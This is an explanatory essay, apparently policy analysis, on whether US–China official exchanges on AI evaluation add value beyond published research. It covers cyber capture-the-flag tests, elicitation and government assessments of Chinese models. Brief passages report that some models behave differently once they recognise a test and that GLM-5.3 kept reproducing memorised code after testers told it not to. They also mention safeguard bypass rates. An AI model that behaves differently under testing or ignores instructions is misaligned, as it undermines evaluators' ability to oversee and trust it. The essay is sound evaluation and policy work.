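# Whether official exchanges on AI evaluation add value beyond published research

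## What an evaluation exchange is and what the dispute is about

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bears on its risks, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. AI companies evaluate their own models, and since 2023 a few governments have run evaluations as well. An official evaluation exchange is direct contact between those governments' testing bodies about how they test, ranging from a meeting to a joint test of the same model. Allied governments already hold such exchanges. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

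The dispute is over whether an exchange would give either side anything it couldn't get by reading. Much about evaluation is already public. Companies and institutes publish papers, testing code, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and reports on new models. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, and practise evaluating it independently. Together, these resources make up the open record, which is large enough that the value of a meeting isn't obvious. That value depends on what goes into an evaluation and how much of it is published.

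### One cyber test, step by step

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a format it uses extensively, called capture the flag. The evaluators set up a target computer system and hide a "flag" in it, typically a short string of text. They give the model some software tools, and it has to find the flag. Before a government learns anything from this, someone has to build the tasks, get the model to do its best at them, score the attempts and decide what the score means.

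A paper can easily share the tasks by describing the target system and the weakness the model has to exploit, or by including the files. The institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so outsiders can run the same kind of task with the same software. But evaluators have a reason to keep their hardest and most realistic tasks private. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of offensive hacking skill can also be used to train that skill into a model.

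Elicitation means getting the model to do its best through the choice of prompts, tools and settings. Suppose one team gives a model 40 tasks, with a plain prompt and a single attempt at each, and finds 12 flags. Another team gives the same model the same tasks, with better tools, a way of recovering from its own errors and ten attempts at each, and finds 25. The results differ even though neither team has made a mistake. A paper can list the methods, as the AI Security Institute does: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it. But it usually leaves out which prompts failed, how long the team kept tuning, and why the team decided the model could do no better. The institute says it is still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

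In this example, scoring is the easiest part of the evaluation to explain in a published report, because software can check whether the model found the flag. Some cases are still awkward, such as when the model gets the flag through a bug in the test rather than by the intended break-in, but a careful report can list them. Scoring is harder to explain when the answers are open-ended. The institute then has a second language model grade them against a rubric that experts wrote, and checks the grader against scores from human experts. A report can print the rubric in an appendix, but it can't fit most of the arguments about borderline answers through which the experts worked out what the rubric meant.

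Evaluators then have to judge whether a score is concerning. Suppose the threshold for concern is 20 flags out of 40, so that the two teams above would report opposite conclusions. Choosing that number requires a risk model, which is an account of how the measured skill could lead to real harm and who would try to cause it. It also requires a baseline, such as how well human hackers did on the same tasks, how much time they had and whether they could use the internet. The institute aims to say in advance which results would cross each threshold, and it describes this as work in progress. It adds that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. A paper can therefore publish the threshold but leave out most of the reasons for it.

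Sometimes the threshold can't be published either. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 executive order directed American security agencies to develop a classified cyber benchmark, which will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The secrecy reflects a worry that public thresholds would reveal what the government knows about attack and defence.

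### Who does the testing

The US government's main civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the Asia Society says it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it test their advanced models, but it can't license a model or block a release. Other parts of the government have expertise too. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. How much CAISI will add to the public record has become less certain, because in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the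 government put the executive order into effect.

Its closest foreign counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and changed its name in February 2025. The British institute tests some models before release by agreement with the companies and has a memorandum of understanding with the American body. Both countries belong to the International Network, but China does not. The network is a group of government evaluation bodies founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed.

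China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the Western institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it is a network of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China abroad. The network itself doesn't test models, though several of its members do, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image, and for whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues judged that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear.

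Chinese testing isn't negligible, though. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) compares this exercise to the assessments of leading American developers. An American official who wants to compare notes with a Chinese tester therefore has people to talk to, but must first work out which ones. The Beijing Academy would be an awkward choice, since the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025.

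### The argument that an exchange adds nothing

The sceptical argument runs like this:

1. The methods a government needs in order to test a model are already in the open record.
2. A competent evaluation body can learn those methods by reading, and by practising on open-weight models.
3. Anything missing from the open record is missing because its holders want it secret, and they won't hand it to a rival in a meeting.
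4. So an exchange passes on what both sides could have read anyway, or it passes on nothing.
5. Meetings cost officials' time and carry some risk of leaks.

It follows that an exchange about testing is worth nothing, or less than nothing.

The argument above is a reconstruction, and prominent critics of US–China talks argue on other grounds. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft likely. That is nearly the opposite complaint, since theft is a concern only if the talks expose information that isn't already public. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel reports another objection, that Beijing gains from long negotiations that change nothing. Either objection could be right even if the reconstructed argument is wrong.

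Even some people who favour an exchange support the third premise. Knight and Singer want the two governments to discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model to expose its weaknesses, but to withhold their specific tactics, including the methods experts use to elicit dangerous help. Singer (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo expected that institutes might prefer to withhold elicitation techniques even among friendly governments. This is a problem for defenders of an exchange because elicitation, the step they are most inclined to exclude, probably involves more unwritten skill than any other.

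Still, the premise is too strong, because knowledge can be missing from the published record without being secret. Perhaps nobody bothered to write it down, or nobody could, or it didn't exist until two people compared their results. The defenders' three replies all depend on how much valuable knowledge is missing for these reasons.

### Three replies, and what would refute them

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that its holders have not written down or cannot fully write down. If evaluation depends heavily on it, the second premise is false, because a competent team could read everything published and still be unable to do the test properly. Some of what advocates want to discuss does sound like tacit knowledge. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment raised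 the problem of testing systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. He asked how to build a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, that will hold such a model. People often settle practical questions like this by watching someone else do the job.

Most advocates, however, make a weaker claim. Singer argues that tests in both countries are young and mostly unstandardised, and that dialogue can speed up the sharing of good practice. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want government experts to exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods. In China, the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong has called for mutual exchange on evaluation methods, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. But a protocol is a document that a government can post online. The tacit-knowledge reply assumes that even a full written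 record leaves out something useful. It would fail for a particular method if teams with a full written record and no contact reproduced a result about as well, and about as quickly, as teams that had help in person.

A second reply concerns calibration in the judgment step, which means getting two evaluators to interpret the same evidence the same way and agree on when a result counts as dangerous. Adan and colleagues list shared expectations about adequate testing and appropriate thresholds among the benefits of collaboration. The difficulty between Washington and Beijing may begin with vocabulary. Kimmel notes that when Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", the aim may be to protect users or to protect China's own technology from foreign threats, and an agreement means little if each side defines its terms differently.

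Some evidence points the other way. Singer recounts that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the Shanghai laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to his company's. Apparently two groups can get similar results without their governments comparing methods. The calibration reply is about a different question, whether those governments would set the same threshold for danger. The reply fails if evaluators who have never met already interpret the same evidence in the same way, or if a published standard is enough to make them do so.

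The reply based on relationships is that officials who know their counterparts will cooperate sooner, or misread each other less, when something goes wrong. RAND supports this with the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

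Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds a more immediate benefit. An American official can't take a Chinese official's word that China tests for a given risk, but Sheehan argues that conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. That can give confidence in the other side's understanding, whatever its intentions. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat, values the same insight for a less friendly reason. She wants Washington to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to say less.

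The spy-balloon episode of 2023 is some evidence against all this. The US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line and, as Kimmel recalls, the Chinese military did not connect the call. One failed call doesn't show that relationships are useless, and a hotline isn't much of a relationship, but this is the relevant kind of evidence. If officials with a history of contact do no better in a crisis than officials without one, the reply is wrong.

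### What counts as added value

Even if all three replies are true, they might only show that somebody should meet, and many people already do. Track II contact, which IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* defines as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups, is well established on AI. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Steven Kelly, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describes one set of meetings in Shanghai and Beijing as groundwork for more serious dialogue. Ordinary research is an even bigger channel. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Researchers may share a good deal of tacit knowledge this way without officials taking part.

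Officials can bring authority and access to secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed authority at the October event, saying that approval from the top in Beijing matters even if the talks start small, China Daily reported. The people with the most experience of such talks expect less of them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from the unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of meaningful progress, while the other group was more hopeful on nearly all of them. The sample was small, and all thirteen respondents came from one diplomat's contacts and referrals.

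Exchanges carry risks as well as travel costs. Bucknall and colleagues warn that work on evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could leak security information, and that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Adan and colleagues note that companies that voluntarily open their models to a government may stop if they expect it to share the results abroad. Sheehan accepts that some capability will leak and wants to weigh this against the gain in safety, arguing that a country should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

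The added value of an official exchange is what it enables beyond the public record and unofficial contact, minus its drawbacks. For any case, whether it involves AI evaluators or the laser physicists and nuclear scientists who faced similar problems decades earlier, we can ask what the contact supplied and whether publishing more could have supplied it. The exchange deserves little credit if one side could safely have published the missing knowledge but hadn't, because publication would have reached every reader at once. It deserves much more if nobody could have written that knowledge down, or if it was safe to share with one counterpart but not with the whole world.

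## What American and Chinese evaluators can learn without meeting

The sceptics' best evidence is how much foreigners have learned about one Chinese model just by downloading it. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights (the trained parameters) soon afterwards. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested the model. In their simulated attacks, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

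The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the firm's best recorded result for an open-weight model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a detailed report in which it found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

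None of these testers had to meet a Chinese official, because access to the weights was enough. The Asia Society notes that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026. Yet the foreign results fit the developer's own. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai also reports that the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. A Japanese government body and a Chinese company have no particular reason to favor each other, so this is decent evidence that evaluators can measure the same thing without talking.

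### What each side publishes

Anyone who wants to learn AI evaluation from public materials can start with Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. It includes a ready-made agent, a program that lets a model choose an action, see the result and choose again. The tests behind CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) ran on that agent, so a laboratory in Shanghai can start with the same basic software as the US government.

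It can also read the US government's advice on how to use the equipment. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published a document on the statistics of evaluations. It has also drafted one on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Earlier in 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a guide to running benchmarks. It said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Both supporters and skeptics of official exchanges can cite that remark. In a field this young, the Americans may not have much unwritten expertise to pass on, but whatever expertise they do have is less likely to be in a document yet.

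Evaluators can even read the results of other people's meetings online. The International Network has ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a public list of the practices those members agree on and the questions they haven't settled. A Chinese evaluator can read the list without belonging to the network, but doesn't have access to the discussion that produced it.

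(CAISI has a new name. A September 2026 executive order, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its evaluations came out under the old name, so the old name is the more useful one here.)

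China's nearest thing to an official list of frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 in September 2025. It covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over AI systems, and it has a scheme for grading risks. It is useful to Americans for learning which dangers Chinese regulators recognise, but they will learn little from it about how anyone in China tests for them.

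In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an organisation that links the Chinese and Western safety communities. An American team can compare its own extreme-risk results with the laboratory's from that month, as Anthropic's Jack Clark evidently did.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs the most regular Chinese testing. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes the 2026 round. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests cover five categories, including AI smartphones, automated tests of agents, and the safety of models that write code.

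In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But CAICT anonymises most of its findings. For example, it reported that harmful content from "a domestic reasoning large model" from 2025 rose 200% under attack, without saying which model. CAICT could publish the name, but it may prefer not to embarrass companies that volunteer for its tests. If so, it might still name the model in a private conversation.

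Analysts also miss public documents. Ding, who follows Chinese AI policy closely, concluded in 2025 that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking and mostly about hallucinations. He later acknowledged that he had missed its detailed tests of coding models. An American official would have avoided this mistake by phoning CAICT, but hiring another Chinese-speaking analyst would also have worked, so the example only slightly strengthens the case for exchanges.

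### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. Its first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

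CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows what an outside tester can add to a developer's own figures. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks that it had chosen itself, and on those the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to the list beforehand, so it couldn't pick the unflattering benchmarks afterwards.

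To turn nine sets of scores into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the marking of exams. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, or 10^(460/400). So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

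Developers couldn't have trained their models on two of the nine benchmarks, because the tasks weren't public. One was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on PortBench against 78% for GPT-5.5. A suspicious reader in Beijing can't check that. But the same reader can set the private tests aside and still find a wide gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, where the scores were 32% and 71%. (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks, so it's softer than it looks.)

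CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in July. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks, CAISI put it level with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Britain's AISI also found it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

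Later that month the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, before the company had released its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They had the model attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

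The two institutes acknowledge that nobody was defending the simulated network and that setting off alarms did not count against the model. They also say they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, with a wide margin of error. Still, two governments measured the model within a week of its release without needing any Chinese government body to take part.

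A more serious problem with any test built from public code is that the model may remember the code. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. The model had often seen the original programs in training, and code it remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the code is stored in the model's weights. The model also kept reproducing code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Evaluators can write new tasks and keep them private, but then outsiders can't check the results. Publishing the tasks would complete the public record but make the tests less useful, because later models could train on them.

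CAISI's reports also have a political problem. The Asia Society calls American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized". According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate includes evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, which Chinese readers will notice. Even Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who favours an exchange, said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

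Some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and thought GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The reports seem to be written by people trying to get the numbers right. A Chinese official might still doubt those numbers, and publishing more may not change that.

### Rerunning one evaluation

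CAISI documents the GLM-5.2 assessment in more detail than most, so it is a fair test of how much an evaluator can learn from reading alone. The table lists what a team in Shanghai would need to repeat the assessment without CAISI's help.

| What the team needs | Available? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | The weights are on Hugging Face, a public site. CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve. |
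| Computers | Named | Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips |
| Model settings | Yes | CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations. |
| Agent software | Mostly | Inspect's standard agent, but with some tuning for one benchmark |
| Limits on effort | Yes | CAISI gives a budget of tokens (pieces of text) or messages for each agent benchmark. |
| Capability tasks | Eight sets out of nine | Only PortBench is private. |
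| Security and safeguard tasks | Mostly no | CAISI's three purpose-built sets are private. |
| Attacks to try on the model | Partly | Some come from public websites, and others from CAISI's internal attack generator. |
| Comparison models | No | CAISI had American models with some of their safeguards switched off. |
| Data behind the overall ranking | Partly | CAISI gives the formula, but tabulates scores for only five of the 35 models it compared. |
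| A threshold for danger | No | CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with other models and doesn't say what score would be alarming. |

The Shanghai team could, for example, download everything it needs to check whether it gets about the same score as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags record how far the model got, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task, and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags.

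The Shanghai team could also check its test setup without contacting anyone. To check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI reran two benchmarks that Z.ai had already reported and reproduced the results. The Shanghai team could do the same with CAISI's figures. If it also got 91% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it could rule out the more serious setup mistakes.

CAISI, an American government tester, got one elicitation technique from a public web page. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had posted a short prompt on its model's page that told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI used the prompt on the mathematics benchmarks and reprinted it in full. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower.

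Other details are harder to recover. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and tuned the agent "to closely match" the official version, but it doesn't list the changes. It ran the benchmark with a feature named AutoNudge, which the report doesn't explain. The name suggests that it prompts a model to continue when it stalls, which could matter a good deal over 300 messages. CAISI also doesn't report which other setups it tried. These unreported details may or may not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report with the British.

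None of these details looks secret. CAISI could explain AutoNudge in a sentence and post its modified code. It has already promised a longer account of its methods and a fuller description of PortBench. Defenders of an exchange should not count such details as a benefit of meeting unless they can explain why CAISI couldn't publish them in two more pages of the appendix.

For comparison in its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards disabled, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Ordinary customers don't get those versions. According to Baptista and Chen, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted. The Asia Society reports that in 2026 the US government also used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. So American evaluators can study the best Chinese open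 models in detail whenever they like, while Chinese evaluators mostly learn about the best American ones from other people's reports.

CAISI's reports are a good source for Chinese evaluators. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, reports that Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the ExploitBench flags with safeguards off. That result would probably interest a Chinese security official more than anything CAISI found about GLM-5.2.

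An exchange about testing practice wouldn't correct the imbalance in access to American models, because the models belong to companies that share them with CAISI voluntarily. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, but the Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily hear this as a request for sensitive American technology. American officials are therefore unlikely to offer such access at a meeting, even though it is the main thing Chinese evaluators can't get from published work.

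### What the two governments keep back

CAISI keeps some of its test sets private because of their content. One consists of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. Another contains sensitive biological questions, which CAISI uses to measure how often a model answers and in how much detail. It publishes the rates but not the questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of the biological questions than the American models did.

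Security agencies are working with CAISI on a classified cyber benchmark under the executive order of 2 June 2026. It measures, among other things, how well a model can find software flaws and build attacks on them. The order encourages developers of the models it covers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Some in the industry dislike having a test they can't see. Chinese evaluators know that the benchmark exists and roughly what it is for. CAISI's current mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the American testers most likely to attend an exchange aren't in charge of the classified benchmark.

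Officials reportedly paused CAISI's reports in June, but the pause didn't last long for Chinese models, if it ever applied to them. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, the Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September. All three cover Chinese models, so we can't infer from them whether officials are still holding back reports on American ones. The episode does show that publication depends on political permission. Sceptics who say China can simply read CAISI's reports are assuming that CAISI will keep publishing them.

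Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the most secretive kind of evaluation, and outsiders see neither the questions nor the answers from the Top Secret tests of Anthropic's models. But the work also led Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to build classifiers, programs that spot dangerous nuclear conversations. They are sharing the method with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. So even Top Secret work can produce something that its owners will share with a chosen group.

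China withholds information too, though it's harder to say what. The public record includes CAICT's anonymous ratings and the Shanghai laboratory's results, but the security ministries have their own cyber experts, who have little reason to publish. The Asia Society thinks China's technical institutes lack the links with security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions. If so, China may have less secret evaluation work to protect than the United States.

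Developers fill some of these gaps. Z.ai reported no cyber, agent-security or safeguard scores for GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported that two months later it was advertising GLM-5.3's results, including 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Companies tend to publish results they can promote, so a tester who relies on them will hear less about failures.

### Too sensitive to publish, too sensitive to share?

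Sceptics assume that nobody will share secrets with a rival in a meeting. One argument for this is that evaluation material too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to give to a rival government, because that government is one of the readers who would make publication dangerous. If so, an exchange could add value only through material that is unpublished but not secret.

This seems right for the classified cyber benchmark, since an American official who took it to Beijing would be giving it to the people most able to use whatever the threshold might reveal. The Asia Society cites Chinese operations against American infrastructure as a reason cyber is such a sensitive subject for the talks.

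The argument is weaker for biology. People keep lists of dangerous biological questions off the internet mainly because of terrorists and lone amateurs. The Chinese state has plenty of biologists who could write such a list, so it would gain little from the American one. The United States would benefit if Chinese testers got better at testing for dangerous biological knowledge, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, including people who want to kill Americans. GLM-5.2 answers more of these questions than American models do.

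A shared list of questions that a model ought to refuse could leak, and a leak from either government does as much harm as publication. A refusal test also has limited value for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove the refusals, as CAISI says in its report. It might be better to share a way of measuring how much the model knows, but that is more sensitive than the list.

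Some nuclear evaluation material would be easier to share than the rest. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest early topic for technical exchange, since neither government wants these weapons to spread. China already has nuclear weapons, so test questions that would help a beginner wouldn't teach it much. But the Top Secret tests may draw on knowledge that even an established nuclear power lacks, and outsiders can't tell how much. The method behind the classifiers, which private companies already receive, would be easier to share.

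PortBench tests whether models can translate command-line programs from one programming language to another, which isn't dangerous. CAISI keeps the tasks private because a developer could train a model on them and get a high score without making it any better at programming. If CAISI gave the tasks to a Chinese institute and they reached Z.ai, the benchmark would be ruined, and CAISI might not find out for months. But CAISI already runs PortBench on Chinese models, and it could show Chinese evaluators a few examples and discuss the failures without sharing the rest.

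The sceptical argument fails as a general rule because it lumps together harm from a rival, harm from criminals and damage to the test itself, and only harm from a rival is an automatic reason to withhold something from a rival. In practice, it still rules out a lot of sharing. Officials can't hand over classified material just because they can distinguish between these harms, and both countries have done much of their testing on cyber, where the argument is strongest. An exchange might eventually pass on some guarded material on biological or nuclear risks, but it would be unwise to count on that in the first few years.

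That leaves the unpublished knowledge of people who run tests. If the Shanghai team repeated the ExploitBench test on GLM-5.2, following everything CAISI has written down, it might get 15% where CAISI got 21.4%. CAISI could publish its code and an explanation of AutoNudge, which might close the gap. It could also publish complete records of its runs, although those would contain attacks on a real browser engine. If the team still got 15%, it would have to work out by itself which of its many small choices caused the difference. A CAISI engineer who went through the team's records might find the problem in an afternoon, and defenders of exchanges have to show that this help justifies a trip.

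## Joint tests by allied governments, 2024 to 2026

In October and November 2024, evaluators from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same model on the same public benchmarks and met every week to compare results. The International Network was about to hold its first meeting, in San Francisco, and its members wanted to try joint testing. The evaluators chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so each team could run it without the others' help. Because everything the teams needed was public, the pilot is a good test of whether contact adds anything when no one has secret information to share.

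### One model, three scores

One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, is a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that the problems were probably too easy to reveal differences between good models. They used it anyway because they wanted to learn about joint testing and cared little about the scores.

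All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one, a much bigger gap than chance would produce.

The teams then shared their code and their logs of everything the model wrote, and read through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two routine parts of the software, the parser and the token limit. The parser picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the model ends with "so she earns 18 dollars" but the parser is set to find a bare number after a set phrase, it finds nothing, and the program marks a correct answer wrong. If the token limit is too low, the text breaks off before the model reaches its answer, and the program marks that wrong too.

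After the repairs, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%. On GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 questions, the number of answers marked wrong fell from about 133 to about 50, so most of the model's apparent mistakes in the first run were due to faults in the test. Britain's score was 94.8%, about 21 questions below the American score, and the Network counted the two results as agreeing.

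### A gap without a bug

The teams also disagreed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so evaluators can see whether a model makes one up. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

| Team | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | How the team ran SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
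| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

The American team spent extra time on its prompt and got a score more than nine points above the British team's. Debugging couldn't close the gap, because nobody had made an error. If the threshold for concern had been 80, the two scores would have fallen on opposite sides of it.

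The American score is more useful for estimating what a determined user could get out of the model, while the British score may be closer to what happens when someone types in a question without much thought. The teams saw some merit in reporting a range of scores across different prompts, but they didn't agree on how much effort testers should make.

This example supports sceptics of official exchanges. An outside reader can learn most of the reason for the gap from the last column of the table, and could check it by rerunning the test if the teams published their prompts. The meetings helped the evaluators think about how much effort to put into a test, but a good paper could have started the same discussion.

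### Ten languages

The American team had also tested Llama in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written all its worked examples in English. Network members concluded that involving native speakers would make such tests fairer, and the next exercise, in February 2025, was about languages.

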